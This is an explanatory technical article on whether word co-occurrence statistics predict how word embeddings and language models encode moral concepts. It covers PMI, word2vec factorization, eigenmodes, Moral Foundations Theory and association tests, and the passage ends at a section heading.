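# Predicting how language models encode moral concepts from corpus statistics

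## Word counts, vectors and moral concepts

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, called a corpus, and adjust its internal numbers when its predictions are wrong. At this stage nobody gives it a definition of cruelty or a rule against lying, so whatever it learns about such things comes from the text. One of the simplest facts about a text is which words appear near each other.

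Suppose someone counts how often "cruel" and "honest" each appear close to every other English word in a model's training corpus. Could they use those counts to predict where the model will place the two words, without examining the model? They would need to predict which words lie near "cruel", how far away "honest" is, and whether one line or several run from good to bad.

Word counts can predict how a language model arranges some words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) used these counts to derive a circular arrangement of the twelve months, and found the same circle inside a large language model. Their tests covered months, years and places. Predictions about moral words are harder to check because psychologists disagree about how moral concepts fit together, whereas months have an agreed order.

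### Counting neighbours

A co-occurrence count is the number of times two words appear within the same short stretch of text, or window, perhaps ten words long. Raw counts mislead, because "the" appears beside everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate that chance would give:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ]

Here P(a) is the share of windows that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose "cruel" occurs in 1% of windows and "punishment" in 2% (real figures would be far lower). If the two words occurred independently, they would appear together in 1% of 2% of windows, which is 0.02%. Suppose they actually appear together in 0.06%. The ratio is 3, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. In a million windows, the words would appear together 600 times, compared with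 the 200 expected by chance. If they appeared together exactly 200 times, the PMI would be zero, and if they did so only 50 times, it would be about −1.39.

The association described so far is first-order, meaning that two words appear together. Two words have a second-order association when they have similar lists of neighbours, even if they don't appear together. A writer who has just used "cruel" may not need "brutal" in the same sentence, but both words appear near "regime" and "treatment". This complicates the analysis of moral vocabulary, because words with similar neighbours can have opposite moral signs. "Honest" and "dishonest", for example, share many neighbours because people apply both to politicians and salesmen.

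### From counts to vectors

In a vocabulary of 25,000 words, each word has 25,000 PMI values. A word embedding compresses most of that information into a list of typically a few hundred numbers. This list is a vector, which one can picture as a point in space or an arrow from the origin. The programs word2vec and GloVe learn exactly one vector for each word from co-occurrence alone, and Karkada and colleagues build on a proof that relates these vectors to the PMI table.

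The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions score −1. The geometry of a set of words means all the distances and angles among their vectors. The Gram matrix, a table of the inner products of every pair, fixes this geometry and leaves open only how the whole set is rotated or reflected. Two models that arrange the same words identically therefore have the same Gram matrix, even if they use unrelated coordinates.

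A direction is a line through the space along which some concept varies. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, located virtue and vice this way. They averaged the embeddings of a list of virtue words and those of a list of vice words, then classified any other word by the nearer average. When they left out each listed word in turn and classified it using the rest, they correctly labeled it as virtue or vice 90% of the time with embeddings from Google's book corpus. Researchers call this general kind of comparison an association test. It measures whether some words lie nearer to one set of attribute words than to another.

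### Inside a language model

A word embedding has a single vector for "fair", whether the text concerns a trial, the weather or a carnival. A language model computes a new vector for each occurrence, using the words before it, and revises that vector through a series of processing stages called layers. The vector at a given layer is an internal representation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month rather than the verb, the arrangement of the month vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer. Their theory, derived for word embeddings, does not cover this effect of context.

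Directions exist here too, and researchers usually look for them with contrasting sentences. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each kind of moral concern and another 200 or so about breaches of mere convention. For each scenario they recorded the internal representation at the last word or word fragment. The direction for care is the average representation over care scenarios minus the average over a contrasting set. A new sentence's score on care is the inner product of its representation with that direction (scaled to length 1).

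A linear probe reaches a similar result by training a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors and human labels. The classifier learns the weights that best separate the classes, and those weights define a direction. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers add a direction to the model's vectors while it runs (steering) or remove it (ablation), and check whether the output changes.

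Most models that people talk to are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. The counts discussed here come from the pretraining corpus and don't reflect post-training, so comparing a base model with its assistant version helps separate the effects of the two stages. Yu and colleagues compared seven such pairs and found that moral directions were already present in the base models, though post-training altered them.

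### Which moral concepts?

Predicting how moral concepts are arranged requires a list of them. Research on language models mostly takes its list from Moral Foundations Theory. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) present the theory as a pluralist account in which morality rests on several separate concerns, each an evolved response to a recurring problem of social life. They compare these concerns to taste receptors, because the tongue has only a few kinds although the world has many cuisines. The table below follows their list and adds the grouping that the theory's proponents use.

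| Foundation | Recurring problem | Virtues | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Protecting children | Caring, kindness | Individualizing |
| Fairness / cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Fairness, justice, trustworthiness | Individualizing |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Loyalty, patriotism, self-sacrifice | Binding |
| Authority / subversion | Dealing with people above and below in rank | Obedience, deference | Binding |
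| Sanctity / degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness | Binding |

Liberty, the opposite of oppression, is a candidate for a sixth moral foundation. The word "cruel" belongs under care, and "honest" fits best under fairness, beside "trustworthy". The individualizing foundations, which include care and fairness, protect individuals, while the binding foundations, which include authority, hold groups together. Yu and colleagues spell out the geometric prediction that follows, which is that care should lie closer to fairness than to authority.

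The evidence that people's own moral judgments split into individualizing and binding foundations is mixed. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues review a decade of questionnaire studies. Five factors fit people's answers better than one or two, but the fit was still well below the usual thresholds. Their own data from 25 populations led them to divide fairness into equality and proportionality, and the relations among the foundations varied across cultures. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, a study of 11,496 participants, Zakharin and Bates (2021) found seven foundations, although individualizing and binding remained as broader groupings. If a language model doesn't show the split, the problem may therefore be with the theory used to test it.

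Other psychologists deny that there are separate foundations. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, open with a nonsense verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn the man without knowing what gishing is. On Schein and Gray's account, people judge acts against a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient, and the more closely an act fits, the more immoral it seems. Harm here means perceived harm, so people condemn disloyalty or impurity because they see someone or something suffering from it. The foundations are then labels for kinds of values, much as genres are labels for kinds of music.

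The dispute continues. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, restate the harm view as an explanation of why moralities differ. They argue that the ingredients of harm are universal, but culture determines what counts as harm. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies in which people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review by supporters of the harm view, concedes that Moral Foundations Theory dominates the field but argues that its truth and usefulness are greatly overstated.

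Yu and colleagues found separate moral directions in language models and read them as support for pluralism, the view that morality rests on several foundations rather than on harm alone. The support is weak because separate directions are compatible with both theories. Schein and Gray accept that people hold many different values and claim only that perceived harm underlies them. People use different words to discuss treason and filth whichever theory is right, so a system that learns from text should separate the two in either case.

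### Moral words and unpleasant words

"Cruel" and "toothache" are both unpleasant words, but only "cruel" is a moral one. Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a word its valence. Valence correlates so closely with moral sign that a supposed moral direction may be a valence direction.

Xie and colleagues compared their virtue-or-vice scores with people's ratings of how pleasant words are. The correlation was 0.43 across 12,293 words, and 0.38 with embeddings from a smaller historical corpus. They took this as a sign that the method works, because repellent ideas ought to feel unpleasant, though they noted that "dessert" is pleasant without being moral. The correlation could equally indicate that the method picks up pleasantness. Their separate test of whether a word is moral at all has a more serious problem, because they chose words with the most neutral valence as the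 non-moral examples. A classifier could do well on that test by separating pleasant or unpleasant words from neutral ones.

Removing valence from a measure of immorality would also remove part of what it is meant to measure. On Schein and Gray's account, negative feeling is one of three ingredients of moral condemnation, along with a broken norm and perceived harm. Negative feeling is not enough on its own. An adult who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts onlookers, but the act lacks the force of a moral wrong.

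Researchers can choose better comparisons. Yu and colleagues contrasted moral wrongs with breaches of convention, and scored their scenarios with VADER, a rule-based program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 to +1. Loyalty scenarios averaged +0.21, authority scenarios −0.19 and breaches of convention +0.01, so the moral scenarios don't share a negative tone that sets them apart. This rules out a crude confound. However, VADER scores wording, so it can give a positive score to a betrayal described in cheerful words, even though the betrayal is still unpleasant to read about.

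"Good" can also mean different things, such as morally good or grammatically correct. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate only the grammar of sentences, from −10 to +10. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages. Human raters judged grammar separately from morality.

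### Three claims

"Word counts predict moral concepts in language models" can mean at least three things, each harder to establish than the one before.

The safest claim is that co-occurrence counts predict word embeddings, since word2vec and GloVe learn only from co-occurrence. Direct evidence comes from mathematical proofs and from embeddings that researchers train on a corpus whose counts they know. Association tests also test whether the resulting arrangement of words resembles human moral judgment.

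The claim that word counts predict a language model's internal representations needs more evidence than the discovery of moral directions in a base model. That discovery shows that the directions arise in pretraining, but pretraining exposes a model to word order, negation and whole arguments as well as to pairs of neighbouring words. Swapping the man and the girl in the sentence about gishing reverses agent and victim but leaves every count within that sentence the same. If Schein and Gray are right about the template, pair counts therefore leave out something central to moral judgment. The direct evidence comes from comparing counts from a model's own training corpus with the geometry of its internal representations. Showing cause requires a corpus intervention, in which the model is retrained on a deliberately altered corpus to see what changes. Data attribution instead starts with a property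 of the trained model and estimates which documents are responsible for it.

Predicting a model's behavior from word counts requires a link between its representations and its output, and steering experiments provide some evidence for one. Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along their moral directions, and answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. However, questionnaire ratings are a limited measure of behavior, and the experiment did not examine the corpus. A model can also represent morality well but apply that representation where it doesn't belong. In Cho and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.97), but when the model judged the economic value of objects mentioned in the sentences, its ratings correlated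 much more strongly with the morality of the scene (0.73) than with the retail price (0.24).

Testing this last claim requires changing the training corpus and measuring how the resulting model behaves, preferably after post-training. Data curation (choosing, filtering, reweighting or writing training text to get a desired model) depends on the claim whenever the aim is to change how a model behaves.

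## What theory says word counts determine

The claim that co-occurrence counts predict word embeddings rests on a line of proofs that began in 2014 and was still growing in October 2026. The early proofs establish what programs such as word2vec compute from these counts. Later ones assume a simple pattern in the counts and derive the shape that the embeddings of a group of related words must form. The patterns studied so far are pairs of opposites, scales and hierarchies. Moral vocabulary plausibly contains all three, so we can work out what the proofs would imply for words like "cruel" and "honest" if their counts fit the patterns as neatly as the proofs assume.

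### The table behind word2vec

word2vec learns by telling real word pairs from fake ones. Some pairs come from the corpus, and for each of these the program draws k pairs at random. Every word has two vectors, one for when it sits at the centre of the window and one for when it is a neighbour. The program takes the inner product x of the two relevant vectors and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), that the pair is real.

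In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products are best for this task. Suppose training can set the value for each pair freely. The best x is then the one at which the odds of the pair being real, e^x, equal the number of real occurrences divided by the number of random ones. Taking logarithms gives

x = PMI(a, b) − log k

In the earlier example, "cruel" and "punishment" appeared together 600 times where chance would give 200. With k = 1 the odds are 3 to 1, and x is the PMI, 1.10. With k = 5 there are 1,000 random pairs against 600 real ones, and x drops to −0.51. The shift is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change their ranking. Word2vec never builds a PMI table, but its training searches for short vectors whose inner products reproduce one, which is called factorizing the table.

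The proof assumes that the vectors are long enough for every inner product to take its own best value. Real vectors are much too short. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors of at most 1,000 numbers on a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 1, word2vec missed the best possible value of its training objective by 31.4% when vectors had 100 numbers, and by 7.4% when they had 1,000. Vectors this short can't fit every word pair exactly, and training leaves larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. The proof gives the best inner products for sufficiently long vectors, but not the ones word2vec reaches with shorter vectors.

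### Modes of the table

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved for the compromise in a close approximation of word2vec. Their version has a slightly different target from PMI:

M(a, b) = [ P(a, b) − P(a) × P(b) ] / ( ½ × [ P(a, b) + P(a) × P(b) ] )

If two words co-occur at r times the chance rate, M is 2(r − 1) / (r + 1). For r = 3, M is 1.0 and the PMI is 1.10, and for r = 1.5, M is 0.40 and the PMI is 0.41. The two measures diverge for words that co-occur far less often than chance. A pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity but an M of −2.

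The result depends on eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M is a pattern of scores, one for each word, with the following property. If a word's M with each word (itself included) is multiplied by the other word's score, the products add up to the first word's own score times a constant. This constant is the same for every word and is called the eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue means that the pattern accounts for a lot of the table. The pattern and its eigenvalue together make up a mode.

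Karkada and colleagues proved that the best embedding with d numbers per word keeps only the d modes with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each mode is its score (scaled so that the squared scores add up to 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue. Anyone with the counts can therefore compute the vectors, up to a rotation, without training.

The theory of how training reaches this result makes four assumptions. It replaces word2vec's objective with an approximation that is accurate when inner products are small, and it weights word pairs so that an error on a rare pair counts as much as one on a common pair. It also assumes that the vectors start out tiny and that training takes infinitesimal steps on the whole corpus. Karkada and colleagues regard only the first two as real departures from word2vec. They list as a limitation that they use the same vector for a word whether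 it is the center word or a context word. They expect their derivation for a random starting point to be rigorous, but have not shown that it is.

These simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. With a corpus of two billion words from Wikipedia, vectors computed directly from M had 66.3% accuracy on a standard set of analogy questions, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 8.4% for vectors computed in the same way from the raw PMI table.

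The strongest modes on Wikipedia corresponded to the broad topics of biography, government and geography. Subtler contrasts, such as the one between "went" and "going", didn't match any single mode. A few strong modes carried most of the contrast and many weak ones added noise, so lengthening the vectors made the contrast clearer at first and then less clear. In a full vocabulary, a contrast between good and bad would probably be a similar blend of modes, but the structure is much simpler within a small set of words.

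### Four moral words

Take two approving words, "kind" and "honest", and two condemning words, "cruel" and "corrupt". The counts here are invented for illustration. Words on the same side co-occur at three times the chance rate (and each word does so with itself), while words on opposite sides co-occur at 1.5 times the chance rate. The table M is then:

| | kind | honest | cruel | corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
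| kind | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| honest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| cruel | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| corrupt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If all four words score +1, every row adds up to 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4, so this pattern is a mode with eigenvalue 2.8. If the approving words score +1 and the condemning words −1, the row for "kind" gives 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.4, so the eigenvalue is 1.2. The other two modes have eigenvalue zero. The embedding therefore has one component that all four words share and a weaker good–bad axis.

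Scaled scores have magnitude ½, so "kind" is at (½√2.8, ½√1.2), or about (0.84, 0.55), and "cruel" is at (0.84, −0.55). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine equals their inner product, which is 0.7 from the shared component minus 0.3 from the good–bad axis, or 0.4. The two opposites are therefore about 66 degrees apart, closer than two unrelated words, which are at right angles.

The shared component reflects the appearance of all four words in passages that judge people, so it could be called "evaluative". It comes first only because opposites co-occur more often than chance. If the entries of M are a for words on the same side and b for words on opposite sides, the eigenvalues are 2(a + b) for the shared component and 2(a − b) for the good–bad axis, and the cosine between opposites is b/a. If "kind" and "cruel" co-occurred at half the chance rate, b would be −0.67. With a = 1, the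 good–bad axis would then come first, with an eigenvalue of 3.33 against 0.67 for the shared component, and the cosine between opposites would be −0.67.

The order matters when the embedding has few dimensions or training is short. A one-dimensional embedding of the original table would give all four words the same vector. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, a mode with eigenvalue λ emerges after a time of (1/λ) × log(λ/s²), where s² is its small initial strength. If s² is 0.0001, the good–bad axis takes a little over twice as long to emerge as the shared component.

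Subtracting the average of the four vectors removes their shared component and leaves "kind" and "cruel" pointing in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Moral opposites can therefore look similar or opposite in the same embedding, depending on whether a researcher subtracts the average first. The methods of Xie and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues compare the averages of two groups, which largely cancels whatever the groups share.

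Writers may prefer to pair opposites, as in "good and evil", and avoid using two near-synonyms in one sentence. If the two numbers in the table are swapped, so that M is 0.4 within a side and 1.0 across sides, the good–bad eigenvalue becomes −1.2. A model that used the same vector for a word as centre and as neighbour could not reproduce a negative eigenvalue, and all four words would collapse onto one point. But word2vec keeps separate vectors for the two roles. In their 2026 paper on months, Karkada and colleagues showed that if the two sets of vectors start as rotated copies of each other, the learned embedding uses the absolute value of each eigenvalue. The −1.2 then counts as 1.2, and the four words take exactly the positions they had before the swap. "Kind" and "honest" coincide because they have the same neighbours, although they rarely appear together. This is second-order association,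 recovered from first-order counts. In the Wikipedia table for 10,000 words, more than half of the eigenvalues were negative.

The split into a shared component and an axis depends on a symmetry in the table, which stays unchanged when the approving and condemning words are exchanged. Every mode can therefore be chosen to either stay the same under the exchange or flip its sign. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved a more general result in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, for words that a set of exchanges, shifts or rotations can map onto one another. If all of these operations leave the table unchanged, they determine which forms the coordinates can take, and the counts determine only which of those forms are strong.

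Moral words may not have this symmetry. Suppose condemning words appear together more often, at four times the chance rate (M = 1.2), and the other numbers stay the same. The eigenvalues become about 3.03 and 1.38, and condemning words score 28% higher than approving ones on the leading component. That component then partly measures badness, so it is no longer purely "evaluative".

Storan and colleagues also measured how far a symmetry holds. They averaged all the entries that should be equal under the symmetry, then calculated how much of the variation in the real table the averages explained. The averages explained 87% of the variation for the months and 82% for major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. The same check would work for any list of moral words with a proposed symmetry.

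### Good and bad across several concerns

A moral word conveys a particular moral concern as well as approval or disapproval. "Cruel" condemns a failure of care, and "dishonest" a failure of fairness. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) studies words that differ in several two-valued attributes at once, in order to explain why the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

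Their model makes three assumptions. A word is only a list of values for d attributes. Every combination of values exists as a word, so there are 2^d words. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the ratio of a word pair's co-occurrence rate to chance is a product with one factor per attribute.

In a moral version with invented factors, two words get a factor of 4/3 if they have the same sign and 2/3 if they have opposite signs. They also get a factor of 3/2 if they are about the same foundation and 1/2 if they are about different ones. "Kind" then has the following ratios and PMIs.

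| "kind" paired with | Sign factor | Foundation factor | Ratio to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 4/3 | 3/2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| cruel | 2/3 | 3/2 | 1 | 0 |
| honest | 4/3 | 1/2 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| dishonest | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

Subtracting "kind" from "cruel" and adding "honest" gives 0 − 0.69 − 0.41 = −1.10 in the PMI column, which is the entry for "dishonest". In the ratio column, it gives −0.33 instead of 0.33. PMI works because the logarithm turns products into sums, which vector arithmetic can handle. The PMI check also succeeds against every other word. Korchinski and colleagues proved that in their model the analogy holds exactly for embeddings built from PMI, however strong the attributes are. For embeddings built from raw ratios, it holds only approximately, and only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and the vectors have at most d + 1 numbers.

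For morality, independence means that moving from a word of praise to a word of blame multiplies the co-occurrence counts with other words by the same factors, whichever moral foundation is involved. If this holds, word embeddings have a single direction from good to bad for care, fairness and the other foundations. But blame for cruelty might raise the counts for "hospital" and "police" while blame for dishonesty raises those for "bank" and "election", beyond what the difference in subject between care and fairness explains. The two foundations would then have different directions from good to bad. The number of such directions in word embeddings therefore depends on the co-occurrence counts.

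The assumption that every combination of attributes exists is false for any language, but Korchinski and colleagues showed that analogies can still work very well when it fails badly. They simulated words with 12 attributes, deleted 85% of the words at random, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added noise.

The words must be missing at random, though, and the gaps in moral vocabulary are not random. Few words for good deeds are unpleasant, and few words for bad deeds are pleasant. Suppose that moral sign and valence affect counts with equal strength and have a correlation of 0.6 across the vocabulary. Under the model's algebra, each mode then combines morality and valence. The first mode contrasts good, pleasant words with bad, unpleasant ones and has a relative strength of 1.6. The second has a strength of 0.4 and is the only one that distinguishes the two attributes. An embedding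 with few dimensions could keep the first mode and drop the second, losing the distinction between moral sign and valence.

The four-word table has the same weakness. If we replaced its words with "dessert", "holiday", "toothache" and "nausea" but kept the numbers, the same two components would appear, so we can't tell from the algebra that the axis is moral.

### Scales and family trees

Some moral differences are matters of degree. "Rude", "cruel" and "monstrous" might be three points on a scale of severity. For such attributes, Karkada and colleagues (2026) assume that the ratio to chance depends only on how far apart two words are on the scale, not on where they sit. On a closed loop such as the calendar, the modes are then waves. The slowest wave is usually the strongest, and the two slowest together trace a circle. On a scale with two ends, they trace a bent line.

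Three words are enough to show the bend. Let M be 1 for a word with itself, 0.6 for neighbours on the scale, and 0.36 for "rude" with "monstrous" (these numbers are also invented). The strongest mode, at 2.05, has the same sign for all three words. The next, at 0.64, is +1 for "rude", 0 for "cruel" and −1 for "monstrous", which puts the words in order of severity. The last, at 0.31, has one sign for the two ends and the opposite sign for the middle, which pulls "cruel" off the straight line between the other two.

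For longer scales, Karkada and colleagues derived the whole curve, assuming that words are evenly spaced and that M falls exponentially with distance. The size of each wave is √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), where k is how fast the wave oscillates along the scale and σ is how far the association reaches, so faster waves are weaker. They also proved that, for evenly spaced words on a loop, a linear probe can recover a word's position from only a few components. If stronger waves are always slower, the squared error falls at least as fast as one over the number of components, once that number is large. A probe that successfully recovers "severity" could therefore be picking up a smooth trend in the counts.

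Even the main examples depart from the assumption that no point on the scale is special. Wikipedia has so much text about the two world wars that the curve for historical years has kinks at those dates. A scale of wrongdoing could have similar kinks wherever people write far more about one crime than about those next to it on the scale.

 

Moral terms also form families, since honesty is a virtue and cruelty is a vice. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to such families, which they represent as trees. The trees come from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". They assume that M is positive, depends only on the number of steps between two words in the tree, and shrinks with every step. They ignore random fluctuations around this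 rule and prove their theorems for trees in which every branch splits in two.

Under these assumptions, the modes can be chosen so that each one either varies only with a word's level in the tree or contrasts the two sides of one split. The strongest mode has the same sign for every word. The leading mode for a split is at least as strong as the leading mode for any split lower in the tree.

A small example tree has "conduct" at the top, "virtue" and "vice" below it, "kindness" and "honesty" under "virtue", and "cruelty" and "deceit" under "vice". M is 1 for a word paired with itself and halves with each step along the tree between two words. The shared mode then has an eigenvalue of 2.64, the split between virtue and vice 1.5, and the splits within virtue and within vice 0.75 each.

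The tree could instead have care and fairness as its main branches, with a good and a bad word under each. The leading split then separates care from fairness. Good and bad are separated only lower down, along one direction for care and another for fairness. The theorems give the geometry once the tree is known, but the word counts are needed to determine which tree fits.

### Why deleting a pair changes little

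The theory predicts that deleting the sentences in which two particular words appear together usually won't alter the geometry, even if the geometry comes from word counts. Deletion experiments on months and analogies support this prediction.

If we extend the four-word example to 100 approving and 100 condemning words with the same values of M, each row adds up over 200 words, so the eigenvalues grow to 140 for the shared component and 60 for the good–bad axis. If we then set M to zero for one pair of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", two entries of the table change by 0.4, one in each word's row.

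Two standard results limit the effect of the change. Weyl's inequality limits how far any eigenvalue can move to the size of the change, measured by the most it can stretch any pattern of length 1. That size is 0.4 here, so the axis keeps an eigenvalue between 59.6 and 60.4. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a mode's pattern of scores turns only slightly if the change is small compared with the gap between the mode's eigenvalue and the nearest other one. The gap here is 60, and the axis turns by less than one degree.

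Deleting 100 pairs at once can be just as harmless. If each approving word is matched with one opposite and all 100 pairs are set to zero, each word loses only one of its 100 opposites. The eigenvalues become 139.6 and 60.4, and the two patterns don't change. Korchinski and colleagues used the same kind of argument to explain why "king" and "queen" keep their relation after every such male–female pair is deleted.

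This works only if the vectors have few dimensions. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the new zero exactly, but one that keeps only the two strong modes cannot represent the exception, so it places "kind" and "cruel" at almost the same angle as before.

The number of words behind an axis matters more than any single pair. The table below adds a second disturbance, random noise of typical size 0.5 in every entry. The effect of this noise grows roughly as the square root of the number of words, while the eigenvalues grow in proportion to that number.

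| Words per side | Shared component | Good–bad axis | Largest shift from one deleted pair | Approximate shift from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 140 | 60 | 0.4 | 14 |

Noise can overwhelm an axis defined by two words on each side, but not one defined by 100. A broad contrast between good and bad should therefore be less affected by noise than one that relies on a few specialised words, such as a contrast between chastity and its opposites.

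To explain why so many words would follow the same pattern, Karkada and colleagues propose a latent variable, a hidden property of the passage that affects many words together. For months, this variable is the time of year. "Ski" becomes more likely in winter passages and "beach" in summer ones, and the model assumes that words occur independently of one another once the season is fixed. Averaging over the seasons then gives a PMI that depends only on how far apart two words' seasons are. The months' circle comes from the whole seasonal vocabulary, so it remains without the 144 entries that link months to months. The proof holds for a fixed number of dimensions as the number of seasonal words grows without limit.

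A moral counterpart would be a hidden variable for whether a passage approves or condemns. Suppose that two-ninths of passages approve of someone, two-ninths condemn someone and the rest do neither. Suppose also that an approving word occurs at 3.55 times its average rate in approving passages, at 0.95 times in condemning ones and never in the rest, and that the reverse holds for condemning words. Averaged over all passages, two words from the same side then occur together at three times the chance rate and two words from opposite sides at 1.5 times, which are the values in the four-word table. In this model, removing sentences that contain both "kind" and "cruel" does not remove the hidden variable, and hundreds of other words still reflect it.

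### Where the proofs stop

All these theorems concern embeddings with one fixed vector per word. A language model learns to predict the next word from everything before it, so its target is much larger than a table of word-pair counts. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the pair table has 100 million entries, and a table of three-word sequences would have a trillion. The model's target also includes word order, which pair counts don't record.

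*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorization approach to next-word prediction and treats concepts as the main components of the training statistics. However, it builds on exact training solutions that require a squared-error objective, while language models usually train on cross-entropy. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes a test on artificial sequences in which each token depended on the order of the previous three. When the model fitted the data well, the distances between the learned token vectors closely tracked the differences between the tokens' context distributions. This supports a link between geometry and context statistics, but these contexts contain more information than pair counts.

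The order in which language models learn is also a reason to expect pair counts to matter in larger models. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned simple correlations between words before more complex ones, so later learning may build on a geometry that pair counts have already shaped. Both Karkada and colleagues and Nava and Wyart report matches in real language models that fit this idea, but these are observations that do not follow from the theorems.

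Ambiguous words are a further difficulty, and the researchers mostly avoided them. Karkada and colleagues left out "May" when they fitted the circle of months to word embeddings, and Nava and Wyart excluded ambiguous words from their trees. A study of moral vocabulary can't exclude such words so easily, because "good", "right", "fair" and "just" all have common non-moral uses.

No theorem shows that moral words satisfy any of the assumptions. Researchers have checked the symmetries only for subjects such as months, places, chords and stars. Each rival account of morality implies a different pattern in M, and deciding between them requires counts from a real corpus.

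## Association tests, from pleasantness to right and wrong

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure associations in people. A participant sorts words with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Most people are faster in the first arrangement, and the difference in reaction time gives the score. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced a version for word embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Researchers have used WEAT to measure pleasantness far more often than morality, and most of the evidence about its reliability comes from studies of gender.

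### How the test works

The test needs four lists of words. Two contain target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects. The other two contain attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size is the average score in X minus the average score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which regroups the target words into two lists of equal size in every possible way and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the value for the original lists.

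Suppose X contains "honesty" and "generosity", with scores of 0.20 and 0.10, and Y contains "theft" and "cruelty", with scores of −0.05 and −0.15 (the numbers are invented). The averages are 0.15 and −0.10, so the difference is 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.155, which makes the effect size about 1.6, well above the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large. But there are only six ways to split four words into an X pair and a Y pair. The real split has the largest statistic of the six, 0.50, so p is 1/6, the lowest value possible with two words in each set.

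Software can hide this limit. The published formula counts only the splits whose statistic is strictly larger than the real one, which would give a p-value of zero here. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues' code drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and took the p-value from its tail. For our four words that gives about 0.05, while the supplement's exact version, which counts ties, gives 1/6. With eight words in each target list there are 12,870 splits, and with 25 there are more than 100 trillion, so the limit only matters for short lists.

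The effect size also discards information. If we divided all four scores by 100, it would still be 1.6, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. It would also stay at 1.6 if we added 0.3 to each score, although "theft" and "cruelty" would then be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. *ML-EAT* (2024) reports a real case in which young people's names score higher on pleasantness than old people's names, with an effect size of 1.21, but both sets are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. Bryson (2017), one of the test's creators, similarly warns that the IAT compares two pairings at once, so it does not quite measure whether "people find flowers more pleasant than insects".

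### What the test found

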